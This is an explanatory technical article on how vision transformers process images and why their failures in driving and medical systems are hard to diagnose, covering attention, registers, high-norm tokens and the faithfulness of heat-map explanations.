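# Vision transformers in safety-critical systems: diagnosing failures and the limits of end-to-end testing

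## How a vision transformer turns an image into a decision

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches linked by self-attention, which lets every patch exchange information with every other. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Most image recognition at the time relied on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

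Engineers use vision transformers, or propose them, for tasks in which a wrong output can injure someone, such as driving and reading medical images. When such a system makes a mistake, its developers have to find the cause, and they would like to know whether better testing could have caught it. Both jobs are hard, and much of the difficulty comes from the computation between the pixels and the output. ViT-B/16, the "Base" model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, is a convenient example. It has 86 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while some later vision transformers have billions.

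### From pixels to tokens

Take a colour photograph of a street, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, with a pedestrian at the edge of the road. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. The model first cuts the picture into square patches. Their number is

N = HW / P²

where H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels and P is the side of a patch. Here that gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. Written out as a list, one patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

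The model then multiplies each list by a trained matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch inside the network. In ViT-B/16, each token has 768 numbers, the same as the list, but the two lengths don't have to match. The larger ViT-L/16 uses the same patches but has tokens of 1,024 numbers. The model also adds a class token at the front, which doesn't represent any patch, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and the final output depends on what the later layers add to it.

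Nothing so far records where a patch lay in the picture, and self-attention would give the same result if someone shuffled the patches. So the model adds a learned position vector to each token. Before training, these vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches had similar position vectors after training, and that the rows and columns of the grid were recognisable.

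Designers build the neighbourhood structure into every layer of a convolutional network, but a ViT has to learn nearly all of it and so needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet alone, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, without strong regularisation (measures against overfitting), the models were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With far more data, the ViTs were more accurate, and the best one reached 88.55 per cent on ImageNet after pre-training on 303 million images. How a ViT treats spatial relations therefore depends mostly on its training data, which matters when tracing the cause of a wrong output.

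### Self-attention, with numbers

The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, followed by a small two-layer network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

In the attention step, trained matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key yields a score, and the score determines how much of the other token's value goes into the update. Vaswani and colleagues write this as

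Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. The raised T swaps the rows and columns of K, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). These dot products are the scores. The model divides each score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. In ViT-B/16, dₖ is 64, so the model divides by 8. Softmax then replaces each score s with eˢ and divides it by the sum of eˢ over its row, so that each row contains positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the attention weights, and multiplying them by V gives a weighted average of the values for each token.

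Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from becoming more extreme as the vectors get longer. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that extreme scores push softmax into a range where training signals almost vanish.

A small example has three tokens: the class token, patch A with the pedestrian, and patch B with empty road. Each key has four numbers, so √dₖ = 2, and each value has two. The class token's query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

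| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | eˢ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| Patch A | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| Patch B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (4, 2) |

The weighted average of the values is about (1.07, 7.14), close to what patch A alone would give. Suppose something bright appears on the road and the key of patch B becomes (3, 1, 0, 0). Its dot product rises to 6 and its attention weight to 0.71. The weight of patch A drops from 0.67 to 0.26, although nothing about the pedestrian has changed. Because the weights in a row must add up to 1, a change in one patch changes the weights of all the others.

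One such calculation is an attention head. Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs 12 heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs (12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token) and mixes them with another matrix.

| Stage | Dimensions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 numbers |
| Tokens entering the first layer | 197 × 768 | 151,296 numbers |
| Attention weights in one head | 197 × 197 | 38,809 |
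| Attention weights in all 144 heads | 12 × 12 × 38,809 | 5,588,496 |
| Class token after the last layer | 1 × 768 | 768 numbers |

A single image produces about 5.6 million attention weights. The model computes these anew for every image, whereas its 86 million trained weights stay fixed once training ends. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the number of tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues usually fine-tuned their models (trained them further for a particular task) on images of 384 by 384 pixels, and at that size the same 144 heads produce roughly 48 million attention weights.

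Self-attention also differs from convolution in how far information travels. A convolutional layer connects each position only with its surroundings, so linking opposite corners of the image takes many layers. In the early layers, an engineer can therefore rule out most of the image as an influence on a given internal value. This isn't possible in a ViT, because every token can depend on all 196 patches after one attention step. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head in trained models combined information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of the image, while others stayed local.

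### Adding up and rescaling

The model adds the result of each attention step to the token, and does the same with the result of the MLP. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced this method for convolutional networks as y = F(x) + x, where x is the input to a block of layers, F(x) is what the block computes and y is the output. The added x is the residual connection. The class token at the end of ViT-B/16 therefore equals its starting vector plus 24 updates, two from each layer. One can list these updates separately, but each depends on the ones before it, so they are not independent causes of the decision.

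The model also rescales the tokens before every attention step and every MLP to keep their numbers in a workable range. It uses layer normalisation, which *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) proposed as an alternative to batch normalisation. In a ViT, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. A token with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.24, so it becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the learned scale and shift. Doubling all four numbers gives the same result. The mean and standard deviation come only from the current input, so the calculation is the same in training and in use.

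Batch normalisation works across images. During training it takes one feature, such as the response of one filter, and computes the mean and variance of that feature over a batch of pictures. In use there may be only one picture, and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, its output should not depend on which other pictures happen to be in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, therefore had the network keep averages from training and apply them unchanged:

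x̂ = (x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε)

Here x is the feature's value for the current image, E[x] and Var[x] are the stored mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and x̂ is the normalised value. If the stored mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 9 becomes 2. If a defect doubles the 9 to 18, the normalised value rises to 6.5.

A network with batch normalisation thus contains a record of its own normal activity in each layer. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied vision models that break when someone moves them into a new system. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, they point out that the convolutional network ResNet-50 has such a record and ViT-B/16 has nothing comparable, which makes small faults harder to find. This difference comes from the choice of normalisation and has little to do with attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced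 batch normalisation with group normalisation in the convolutional networks they used for comparison. Those networks lack the record too, because group normalisation, like ViT's layer normalisation, computes its statistics from each input.

### The output head

After the twelfth layer, ViT-B/16 discards the patch tokens. It normalises the class token and passes its 768 numbers to the output head, which after fine-tuning is a single matrix with one column for each possible class. The output head returns one score per class, and for ordinary classification the class with the highest score is the answer. Because the patch tokens are discarded, only 197 of the 38,809 attention weights in each of the last layer's attention heads can affect the result, namely those in the class token's row. Across the whole network, about 5.1 million attention weights can still affect it.

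A class score is a decision only in a limited sense, because whether a car brakes depends on how the software around the network uses the score.

### End-to-end and modular systems

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. In a modular system, each part has its own specified output. A detector reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a predictor estimates where that person will be in two seconds, and a planner works out how to brake. An engineer investigating a collision can check each of these outputs against what happened. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole system together to turn camera images into steering and braking commands, without specifying intermediate outputs. The system therefore doesn't have to produce a separate pedestrian detection that the engineer could check.

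The modular design also has drawbacks. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a modular system's failures are relatively easy to interpret, but argue that the interfaces between modules are brittle. A detector may do well on a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner never receives the information the detector leaves out.

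Guan and colleagues also use "end-to-end" for systems that produce structured intermediate results, provided that training couples these results to the final driving task. UniAD, for instance, organises detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around a planning objective. An investigator can examine more in such a system than in one that maps camera input directly to steering, so the label alone indicates little about how inspectable a system is.

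The label "end-to-end" does not indicate whether a system uses a vision transformer either. PilotNet, the standard early example of learned steering from camera images, was a convolutional network, and a ViT can serve as the detector in a modular car. Among the research systems that the survey covers, TransFuser uses a transformer to fuse several kinds of sensor input, and DriveTransformer uses one for end-to-end driving. Both are proposals that researchers have tested on driving benchmarks. A transformer in a car also need not be a ViT like ViT-B/16, because its tokens may stand for objects or map elements instead of image patches. Outsiders often cannot determine whether a commercial car uses a ViT, and Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems whose makers disclose too little for a comparison.

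Interest in using vision transformers in medicine goes back to the original paper. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their models on 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each, including a group of tasks that used specialised images such as medical and satellite pictures. The top two models in that group performed about equally, while the largest ViT led on everyday photographs. These results are evidence about how the models transfer to unfamiliar kinds of image, but they don't show how the models would perform in a clinic.

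### Faults, learned errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as separate threats to a system. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) gives the usual definitions: a fault is an internal defect, an error is the wrong internal state that results when the defect becomes active, and a failure is the deviation that an observer can see. But *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the terms change meaning from one standard to the next. For learned vision systems, the most useful distinction is between a model that has changed since its release and a model that learned the wrong thing.

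A failure is an output that violates the task's requirements. If a pedestrian is in the road and the system reports an empty road, that is a failure, whatever the cause.

A fault is a defect in the weights, the input processing, the reading of the outputs or the hardware that makes the deployed model differ from the released one. Li and colleagues give the example of a camera pipeline that delivers the colour channels in reverse order. Each patch still yields 768 numbers for the embedding matrix to multiply, but the matrix now multiplies blue values by the weights that training fitted to red. The model runs without raising an error and returns plausible outputs, some of them wrong.

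A learned error is a systematic mistake that an intact model makes because of its training. Suppose a model misses pedestrians at night because nearly all the pedestrians in its training images appear in daylight. Its weights are exactly as the developers released them, so reinstalling the original file would not fix the error.

Li and colleagues claim that when a trained vision model fails in deployment, the cause is rarely bad weights and usually something that changed on the way to deployment. Their experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers planted the faults themselves and did not count how often each kind occurs in the field. Safety analysts have to allow for both causes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does so for a camera system that must recognise a sign and raise an alert. Its fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine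 into a failure, has one entry for insufficient performance of the learned detector and another for random hardware failures.

Road-vehicle standards make a similar distinction. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but performance is still inadequate. A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), brings the two together for AI components and lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The distinction is not always clear, since a sensor whose calibration drifts with age can fall under either of the older standards, depending on how the analyst describes the cause.

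## In what sense a vision transformer is a black box

People have called neural networks black boxes since the early days of deep learning. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) use the phrase in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* for systems that even their builders cannot understand. In safety debates, people use it for three different problems, each of which needs its own remedy.

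Sometimes the developer withholds a model's weights. Zimmermann and colleagues compared vision models of different sizes but had to leave out the largest one then known, a ViT with 22 billion weights, because its developers had not released it. Outsiders who investigate a crash may also lack access to the weights, or may receive only redacted files.

In other cases the weights are open but the computation is too complex to follow. Anyone can download a ViT-B/16 and print its 86 million weights, along with the 5.6 million attention weights it computes for one photograph. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, but a reader could not tell from the printout why the model missed a pedestrian.

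The remaining problem is that there is no specification of what any internal part should do. In the three-token example above, the attention weight of the patch with the pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.26 when something bright appeared on the road. The calculation is simple enough to check by hand, but without a specification of what the weight should have been, nobody can call 0.26 a malfunction.

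Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders access but does not solve the other two problems. The weights of DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained on images without labels, are public, yet some of its own developers later had to investigate it. They noticed that LOST, an algorithm that finds objects in images without labelled examples, worked well with the older DINO model but poorly with DINOv2. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the poor results to a small number of background patches whose tokens the model was using for something else. The developers had not known this in advance, and they could not look up whether it was a defect. They concluded that the behaviour was not bad in itself but happened in the wrong place.

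### Mixing across the whole image

Part of the complexity comes from how early a ViT combines information from distant parts of the picture. Within a year of the ViT's publication, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the internal activations of several ViTs with those of ResNets, the convolutional networks that introduced residual connections. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two layers agree about which images are alike:

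CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

X and Y contain the activations of the two layers, with one row per image and the mean of each column subtracted. XXᵀ is a table of similarities between all pairs of images, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Suppose a layer has one unit, with the values 1, 0 and −1 for three images. Its CKA with a layer that has the values 2, 0 and −2 is 1, because CKA ignores overall scale. Its CKA with a layer that has the values 1, −2 and 1 is 0.

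The ResNets showed distinct stages, with low similarity between early and late layers, while the layers of a ViT were similar throughout. The lower half of one ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the last third of the ViT's layers had no close match in the ResNet. An engineer trying to find where a computation went wrong therefore has fewer natural boundaries to use in a ViT.

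Raghu and colleagues found two main reasons for the difference. The first was the global attention heads that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had noticed in the lowest layers. The more global a group of heads was, the less its output resembled early ResNet layers. The second was that the residual connections carried a larger share of the signal than in a ResNet. When the researchers trained ViTs without these connections in one middle block, performance dropped by 4 per cent and the layers before and after that block no longer resembled each other.

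Despite this early mixing, tokens kept information about their position. In the final layer, tokens from the interior of the image were still most similar to their own patches, and this link was clearer than in the ResNet. The link weakened when the researchers trained a ViT to classify from the average of all tokens instead of a class token. These results are for models from 2021, and Raghu and colleagues cautioned that CKA reduces a comparison to one number and can miss finer differences.

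### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

Darcet and colleagues measured the norm, or vector length, of each output token in DINOv2. In the largest model, most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37 per cent of the tokens had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens mostly came from patches that looked like their neighbours, such as patches of uniform background. They became distinct from other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training was complete.

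To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers trained linear models to extract information from one token at a time. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues later repeated most of these tests in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest DINOv2 model.

| What the linear model had to predict | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens | Source |
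|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | Darcet and colleagues |
| Position of the patch | 45.5 | 7.6 | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| ImageNet class of the whole image | 65.8 | 69.0 | Darcet and colleagues |
| ImageNet class of the whole image | 50.0 | 68.3 | Baxevanakis and colleagues |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1 | 79.1 | Darcet and colleagues |

The gaps differ in size between the two studies but run in the same direction. A high-norm token holds little information about its own patch and a lot about the whole image. For example, a token from a patch of empty sky may hold the best information about which aircraft is in the photograph, so an investigator would be wrong to read it as a record of that patch.

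Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information. Registers belong to no patch, and the model discards them at the end. Training with four registers removed the high norms from the patch tokens. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, and its score with LOST on one standard set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. For OpenCLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, the LOST score fell a little, from 38.8 to 37.1. The researchers could not fully determine which aspects of training produce high-norm tokens.

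### What later work found

Registers have become a common part of ViT design. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that high-norm background patches came back when the model was scaled to 7 billion weights. Adding four registers removed them, while changing the attention mechanism removed only some. *ViT-5* (2026) includes registers in an updated general-purpose architecture.

The original description turned out to be too simple. Darcet and colleagues associated high-norm tokens with large models because only the larger DINOv2 models had them, although they also saw them in "Base"-sized models of two other families. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in an even smaller model and concluded that size alone does not determine whether they appear. They also found tokens in DINOv2 that attracted a lot of attention without having a high norm, and *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025)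 reports that disturbed tokens can even have low norms. A search for extreme values will miss such cases. Designs that process the image at several resolutions also behaved differently. In one, a small Pyramid Vision Transformer, a high-norm token's position could be determined perfectly from the token itself, the opposite of what happens in DINOv2. A rule for interpreting tokens that holds for one ViT may therefore fail for another.

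Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found part of the mechanism in an OpenCLIP model with the ViT-B/16 architecture. The high norms appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons (single numbers inside the MLP) were consistently very active at the high-norm tokens. When the researchers copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the high norm moved to that patch. Changing random neurons had little effect. They could also move the high norms into an extra, untrained token, which then worked much like a trained register.

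This is strong evidence of cause and effect, and the researchers could get it only because the weights were open. Without a specification, an engineer who found these extreme values in a deployed model could easily mistake them for a fault and remove them. When Jiang and colleagues set the neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere, the model's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20 per cent.

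Removing parts to see what they do can also make a part seem less important than it is. If removing one token leaves the output unchanged, that does not show the token was irrelevant, because other tokens may have taken over its role. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes models in which only two or three tokens per image reach extreme values. When the researchers masked those tokens, others replaced them in a roughly fixed order.

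Registers also move the problem of interpretation as much as they solve it. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 models with registers to information from either the patch tokens or the registers. In the two smaller models, the patch tokens alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the two larger models they did not, and in the largest the registers came closer to the normal output than the patch tokens did. For one image, the contribution of the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output of the attention step (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). That was an extreme case, but it is a reason not to treat a clean attention map as an explanation.

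Researchers are still studying what the registers contain. Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that nobody trains registers to hold any particular information, and found no clear gain from giving them to a classifier along with the class token and the average patch token. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, to the outlier tokens of CLIP, the model on which OpenCLIP is based. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, cite analyses that suggest registers encode properties of the whole scene, such as illumination, blur and style. When they used registers as well as patch tokens to generate images, a standard measure of error fell by 9.8 per cent. The registers therefore hold useful information, which researchers had to discover after training.

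### Units with several meanings

Individual units are also difficult to interpret because a unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron is highly active for both bicycle wheels and striped fabric, its activity in a street scene doesn't show which of the two the model detected, or whether it detected either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures polysemanticity by collecting the images that activate a neuron most, representing their content as vectors, and counting the neuron as polysemantic if groups of these vectors point in different directions.

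*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) states that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, but it offers little evidence for this. Of the three works it cites, one is about language models and one is about small artificial networks. The third, SemanticLens, studied trained vision models, including both convolutional networks and ViTs. In the paper's own experiments, people found individual ViT neurons harder to interpret than features extracted from ViTs with sparse autoencoders, but this result doesn't compare ViTs with convolutional networks.

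Zimmermann and colleagues tested the question more directly with human participants. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then judged which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. With natural photographs as examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant.

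The ViT scored below GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that was almost a decade old, but so did ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so self-attention is unlikely to explain the ViT's lower score. Participants did not understand convolutional units well either. Their accuracy fell steeply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme test images for two convolutional models. For ViTs, the experiment covered only units in the MLPs and left out attention heads.

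### Are vision transformers more opaque than convolutional networks?

Vision transformers share much of their opacity with convolutional networks. A company can withhold the weights of either, and training does not specify the internal parts of either. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features in a ViT that respond to curves at particular angles, which the network builds from line detectors much as a well-studied convolutional network does. One difference is that a feature for L-shaped corners responded only when the corner fitted the patch grid, not when it was split across patches. According to the paper, tracing interactions among hundreds of tokens also produces circuits (maps of which features influence which) too large for a person to read, unless researchers average over the tokens, which loses some detail.

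The best evidence for a real difference between ViTs and ResNets comes from *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026). Using ImageNet photographs with one labelled object, the paper measured how often the patch whose features were most similar to the model's summary of the whole image lay inside the box around the object. The patch was inside the box in 68.4 per cent of images for a ResNet and 42.7 per cent for a ViT. With registers, the ViT's figure was 41.5 per cent, so removing the high norms had not helped. The gap also appeared in models trained without labels (71.1 against 45.3 per cent) and with captions (53.9 against 39.8 per cent).

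Shi and colleagues call the cause "lazy aggregation". Labels describe the whole image, and many patches are background, so a ViT can satisfy its training objective by spreading information about the object into the background. As evidence, they covered the pixels of the half of the patches whose tokens were most similar to the summary, and accuracy did not fall. The bias was present from the start of training, whereas high norms appear late, which suggests that high norms are a symptom rather than the root cause.

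Some of the gap may come from the summary, which is a class token in the ViT and an average over all positions in the ResNet. But an experiment within ViTs suggests that attention also contributes. When Shi and colleagues restricted every layer of a small ViT to attention within local windows, the share of images with the top patch on the object rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent.

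These results are compatible with Raghu and colleagues' finding that tokens stay similar to their own patches, because a token can keep traces of its patch and still carry information about an object elsewhere. The main extra difficulty in diagnosing a ViT's failure is that where information sits in the network is a less reliable guide to where it came from in the image. This difficulty may not be permanent. Shi and colleagues also trained ViTs that build the summary only from selected patch features, and report better results on 12 benchmarks, including tests of finding and outlining objects.

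## Whether heat maps show why the model decided

Engineers usually trace an output back to the image with an attribution map, a heat map that scores how much each image region contributed. If a model reports an empty road while a pedestrian is standing in it, the map should show which parts of the image influenced that report. How far engineers can rely on the map depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed.

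Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person expects to see. A heat map with a bright spot on a pedestrian is plausible, but the spot may be there only because people have conspicuous outlines. If a model has learned to recognise pedestrians by the zebra crossing under their feet, a faithful map highlights the crossing and looks wrong. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn that a medical heat map can likewise overlap with a lesion without reflecting the evidence the model used.

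Even the definition of faithfulness involves assumptions. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) lists three, including that different parts of the input contribute independently. In a ViT, however, the parts interact. In the three-token example above, a bright object on the road reduced the attention weight of the pedestrian's patch. A heat map gives each region a single number, so it cannot represent an interaction between two regions.

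### Ways of drawing the map

The simplest method, raw attention, displays each of the class token's last-layer attention weights on the corresponding patch. It assumes that a large weight means a large contribution, but the contribution also depends on the patch's value. Patch A in the example had a weight of 0.67 and the value (0, 10), so it contributed about (0, 6.7). With the value (0, 0), it would have contributed nothing at the same weight. The method also assumes that a token still describes its own patch, which is not true of high-norm tokens.

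Attention rollout takes the earlier layers into account. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrix over the heads to get Aₗ, adds the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and halves the result so that each row still adds up to 1. It then multiplies the layers together:

Rₗ = ½(Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The class token's row of the final product is the map. Take two layers and three tokens, in the order class, A, B. In layer 1, the class token takes 20 per cent from itself and 40 per cent from each patch, while both patch tokens take 20 per cent from A and 80 per cent from B. In layer 2, the class token takes 80 per cent from A and 20 per cent from B. After adding I and halving, the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and its row in the product is

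0.5 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) + 0.1 × (0, 0.1, 0.9) = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35)

Raw attention would rate patch A four times as important as patch B. Rollout rates them equally, because much of what A's token passed on had come from B. But rollout assumes that all heads matter equally and that the residual connection carries exactly half of the signal. It also ignores the value vectors, the MLPs and the class scores. Because it ignores the class scores, it gives the same image identical maps for "pedestrian" and "empty road".

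Gradient-weighted attention adds the class score. For each layer it computes

M = I + meanₕ[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺]

where ∇A records how fast the class score changes when each attention weight changes slightly, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ⁺ replaces negative numbers with 0, and meanₕ averages over the heads. Multiplying the layers together gives the map, as in rollout. A widely used version, which *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes, replaces A inside the brackets with relevance scores. The gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, but softmax makes the weights in a row depend on each other. Dropping the negative numbers is also a problem for anyone investigating a missed pedestrian, because it removes the regions that lowered the pedestrian score.

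Grad-CAM, which comes from convolutional networks, works on features instead of attention weights. It treats each feature k as a small map Aᵏ of the image and computes

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

where αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to 0. The method assumes that each position in the feature map describes the same position in the picture. For a ViT, engineers arrange the patch tokens back into their grid. Since ViT-B/16 discards its patch tokens after the last layer, these tokens have no gradient, and Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, had to use the tokens as they entered the last layer.

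Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. For a layer that forms weighted sums, the rule is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ / zᵢ) Rᵢ

where zᵢⱼ is what input j contributed to unit i, zᵢ is the sum of all contributions to that unit, and Rᵢ is the unit's relevance. If two inputs contributed 8 and 2 to a unit with relevance 5, they receive 4 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel: with 8 and −7.9, the two inputs receive 80 and −79 times the unit's relevance.

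LRP needs a suitable rule for every operation in the network. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values and approximates softmax by a linear function. Another rule treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that the fixed-weight rule preserved 0.82 of the relevance and AttnLRP's rule only 0.29. But fixing the weights leaves out how the image determined them, so this rule could not credit the bright object in the example with drawing attention away from the pedestrian.

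### Testing a map by deleting patches

Researchers have no known account of what a large network computed to check a heat map against, so they test its faithfulness indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove patches from the image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and plot the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly, giving a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

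Choosing what to put in place of a removed patch is difficult. A street scene with black squares is unlike any image in training, so the model may lose confidence because the image is unfamiliar, regardless of what the squares cover. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) argues that this mismatch with the training images often makes poor maps score better than good ones.

Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect on a ViT-based system for breast MRI. They used 1,022 single-breast scans labelled no lesion, benign or malignant, and kept 116 for testing. The system processes a scan slice by slice with a DINOv3 model and then combines the slices. The researchers removed patches by making them black, making them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or blocking them inside the attention calculation. The last method, attention masking, adds no artificial pixels,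 but the model still has fewer patches than usual. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

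The best map beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. The black patches apparently reduced the model's confidence wherever they were, which hid the differences between the maps.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Their figures support a narrower claim, because Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout had the two best scores in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals. The removal method changed how clearly the test separated these two from chance.

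Part of their lead came from knowing which class to explain. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind raw attention (0.407) and plain rollout (0.413). *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for photographs. It scores a map by removing patches in two orders, least important first and most important first, and subtracting the area under the second curve from the area under the first, so higher is better. Rollout scored 0.27 and LRP 0.34 on ImageNet, compared with 0.15 and 0.40 on a two-class task using VOC photographs.

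The MRI study covers one task and a weak model, which classified 57 per cent of the test scans correctly and found 53 per cent of the malignant cases. Explanations of a weak model should still be faithful, but the methods could rank differently on a better model. The study also shows that looking at the maps is not enough to judge how faithful they are. In one malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their deletion scores differed considerably.

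*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared heat maps with records of where people looked in photographs of Mexican buildings. Rollout matched human gaze better than AttnLRP, with a similarity of 0.65 against 0.55. AttnLRP was slightly better on deletion (0.315 against 0.345, where lower is better) but much worse on insertion (0.55 against 0.85). So plausibility, measured as the match with human gaze, did not predict the deletion result, and the two tests of faithfulness ranked the two methods in opposite order.

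In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. When removed areas were set to zero, a small ViT with rollout had a deletion score of 0.211, while the other three networks, with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The order of the networks reversed when these areas were blurred instead. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, scored about 0.1 on all four networks. This is partly to be expected, since RISE builds its maps by the same kind of masking that the test uses.

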